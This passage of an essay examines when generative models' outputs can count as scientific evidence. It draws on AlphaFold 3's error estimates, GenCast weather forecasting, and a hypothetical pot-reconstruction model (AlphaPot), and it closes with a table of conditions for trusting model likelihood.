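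AlphaFold 3 also estimates its own errors. Its main confidence score, pLDDT, predicts on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the distances between an atom and its neighbours will match those in the experimental structure. Two other scores estimate errors in the position of one part of the structure relative to another. The researchers trained the part of the network that produces these scores by comparing complete predictions with known structures, so the scores are learned estimates of error, not likelihoods. On recent structures, they agreed well with actual accuracy.

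Invented regions usually have very low confidence. *AlphaFold 3*, a review article about the system, puts their pLDDT well below 50. But it also reports that they may lack the distinctive appearance that AlphaFold 2 gave to disordered regions, so a biologist who ignores the scores may misjudge the picture.

Chemistry rules out some predictions. Two atoms cannot occupy the same place, and many molecules have a handedness that a prediction must respect. AlphaFold 2's training included penalties for breaking such rules. AlphaFold 3's did not, and the model learns local geometry from examples instead. For the benchmark, the researchers generated 25 predictions per case and divided the ranking score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. Even so, the handedness was wrong in 4.4% of cases. Dividing the score lowers a faulty structure's rank without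 removing it, so if all 25 are faulty, one of them still comes first, whereas a strict filter would give no answer.

A structure can also obey the rules of chemistry and still be wrong. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when it binds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape for both states, including in all ten samples of the unbound protein. Cereblon can take the closed shape, so a check for physical possibility would not reveal the mistake. Abramson and colleagues warn that samples from different random starts do not approximate the range of shapes a molecule takes in solution. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate a shape's probability by counting samples, as forecasters do with an ensemble.

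Feedback on predicted protein structures is also slower than feedback on weather forecasts. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that scientists leave most AlphaFold predictions untested and take them at face value in further modelling, for example when they search for drugs. Experiments come much later. A wrong structure could therefore misdirect a project for years, whereas an error in a weather forecast is obvious within two weeks.

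### Reconstructing a broken pot

Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, consider a task in which the original may be permanently lost. They start with IberianVoxel, a system by Pablo Navarro and colleagues that completes broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models. One network generates shapes and another classifies them by whether they look like scans of real pots. Archaeologists who assessed the results found the style correctly Iberian and rated the reconstructions between good and very good. Their assessment tests plausibility, but a reconstruction can have the right style without matching the original pot.

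Khosrowi and Finn therefore imagine a more advanced system, AlphaPot. Its developers damage or hide parts of pots they have already scanned and train it to fill the gaps. It does this accurately on test pots whose full shape they know. An archaeologist then gives it a broken pot whose missing pieces nobody has found, and it produces a detailed shape that would help an expert work out where the pot came from. Khosrowi and Finn ask whether this shape is only a hypothesis that needs evidence or already evidence for further conclusions, such as those about ancient trade.

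The case for calling it a hypothesis comes from a debate about computer simulations. A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it can't tell an ideal reasoner with the same assumptions anything new. For AlphaPot, let F be the fragment, D the training scans, R the reconstruction and H any claim about the original pot. Then

p(H | F, D, R) = p(H | F, D)

because the program computed R from F and D, and any random numbers it used have no connection with the pot.

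The philosopher Wendy Parker points out that real people are not ideal reasoners. A simulation can give them higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. An archaeologist who has never studied the scans can learn from AlphaPot that they contain evidence for a pot with two handles. Khosrowi and Finn conclude that a well-tested generative model can provide at least higher-order evidence.

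They also explore the bolder claim that AlphaPot's reconstructions are "synthetic evidence", which is new even to experts who have the scans but could not have extracted the pattern. Climate simulations rely on known equations, but no accepted equations describe the "grammar" of Iberian pottery, so AlphaPot has to find patterns that nobody built into it. The claim follows from one philosophical view, on which a pattern of this kind comes into existence only when someone or something works it out.

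The claim about higher-order evidence is convincing. The bolder claim depends on a debatable view of patterns. Settling it would not show how far to trust a reconstruction, because that depends on how often AlphaPot is right about similar pots. Suppose that one and two handles are equally common, and that AlphaPot gets the number right for 90% of similar test pots. For someone who knows nothing about the scans, its answer changes the odds from even to 9 to 1. But an expert who has already reached odds of 9 to 1 for the same answer from the same scans should not raise them to 81 to 1, because the expert's opinion and AlphaPot's are not independent.

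The 90% figure may also not apply to the broken pot. Suppose potters made equal numbers of both kinds, and 7% of the two-handled pots survived whole but only 3% of the one-handled ones. Two-handled pots then make up 70% of a collection of whole pots. If the fragment gives no clue to the number of handles, a model that fits the collection perfectly assigns two handles a probability of 70%. Yet only about 49% of the pots that broke had two handles. The model would show excellent calibration in tests on whole pots, and scanning more whole pots would not correct the error.

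A single detailed shape also hides the alternatives. Khosrowi and Finn note that a generative model samples from a distribution, so researchers can often recover those alternatives. An archaeologist could ask for a hundred reconstructions and see that some have one handle. That would show the uncertainty, but the share with one handle would still reflect the collection.

### Whether a workflow can make up for hallucination

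The successes with weather and proteins suggest a general defence of generative models in science, which we can call the workflow thesis. A model can make errors and still contribute to knowledge. The most dangerous errors change a scientist's conclusions and occur where nobody expects them. In a mature field, scientists can use established theory to prepare the training data and reject impossible outputs. They can also set aside outputs that have low confidence or vary widely across an ensemble. If few dangerous errors get through, the whole procedure is reliable, even though the network alone is not. Reliabilists in the theory of knowledge hold that a true belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. On their view, scientists can gain knowledge from an output of such a procedure before anyone has tested it.

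People use weather forecasts this way. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before a storm has good reason to act on the forecast because of the forecaster's record. It would be odd to call the forecast only a hypothesis until the rain starts.

GenCast's published training loss contains only the weighted squared error, with no penalty for breaking physical laws, and AlphaFold 3 also avoids such penalties. GenCast's physics comes from ERA5, which supplies both the training data and the starting point for each test forecast. Price and colleagues stress that GenCast depends on traditional physical methods for both. In AlphaFold 3, chemical knowledge enters partly through the ranking of finished predictions. The workflow thesis still holds when theory enters outside the training loss, but it does not support the idea that generative models could replace the theories behind their data.

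Good theory also doesn't guarantee that a model's stated uncertainty is accurate. *Trustworthy Scientific Inference with Generative Models* warns that models that infer hidden quantities from observations can give biased or overconfident results even without misspecification, and it proposes a procedure for correcting their stated uncertainty. A workflow therefore needs its own calibration tests.

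For the broken pot, most of these safeguards are weak. A reconstruction has to fit the broken edges and stand upright, but pots with one handle and pots with two can both do that. Developers could train a confidence score like AlphaFold 3's, but if they trained it on whole pots, it would be biased toward the kinds of pots that tend to survive whole. Direct feedback will come only if someone digs up the missing pieces. The workflow thesis is therefore much less convincing here than for weather, even if AlphaPot performs just as well on its test set.

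Archaeologists can still test some consequences of a reconstruction. If the reconstructed shape suggests that the pot came from a distant workshop, a chemical analysis of the clay could support or undermine that origin. The analysis would then provide most of the evidence for trade, and the reconstruction would have suggested the test. A catalogue should also label the reconstruction as one, so that nobody later counts it as another real pot or trains a model on it as if it were real.

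Khosrowi and Finn say that synthetic evidence would never be an end point for historical inquiry. They mention researchers who use language models to let people "query" past societies, and warn of a real risk of "low-cost bogus AI-driven science". An invented fifteenth-century opinion is even harder to check than an invented handle.

### Conditions for relying on likelihood

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often reject a wrong answer immediately, and forecasters can identify a poor weather forecast within days. Many other tasks have only some of these advantages. Protein prediction, for example, has strong chemical constraints but slow feedback. The table lists five conditions to consider separately.

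| Condition | Favours relying on likelihood | Favours a further check or a different criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | The class contains the source, or a member that is close to it on the question at hand. | Even the best member fits badly, or the answer changes with doubtful assumptions. |
| Identifiability | Rival answers give different probabilities to data that someone can collect. | Rival answers fit all the available data equally well, so one should report them all or look for another kind of data. |
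| Feedback | Outcomes arrive often, and future cases come from the same source. | Outcomes are rare, or the cases with known answers differ from the new one, as whole pots differ from broken ones. |
| Strength of constraints | Several answers pass every check, so someone has to rank them. | A proof checker, a test suite or a rule of chemistry can reject wrong answers, so it should come first. |
| Cost of a plausible error | An error does little harm, as in a picture book, or users see the probabilities and can weigh the risk. | One believable error could harm a patient or enter the historical record, so the user needs an independent check or an admission of ignorance. |
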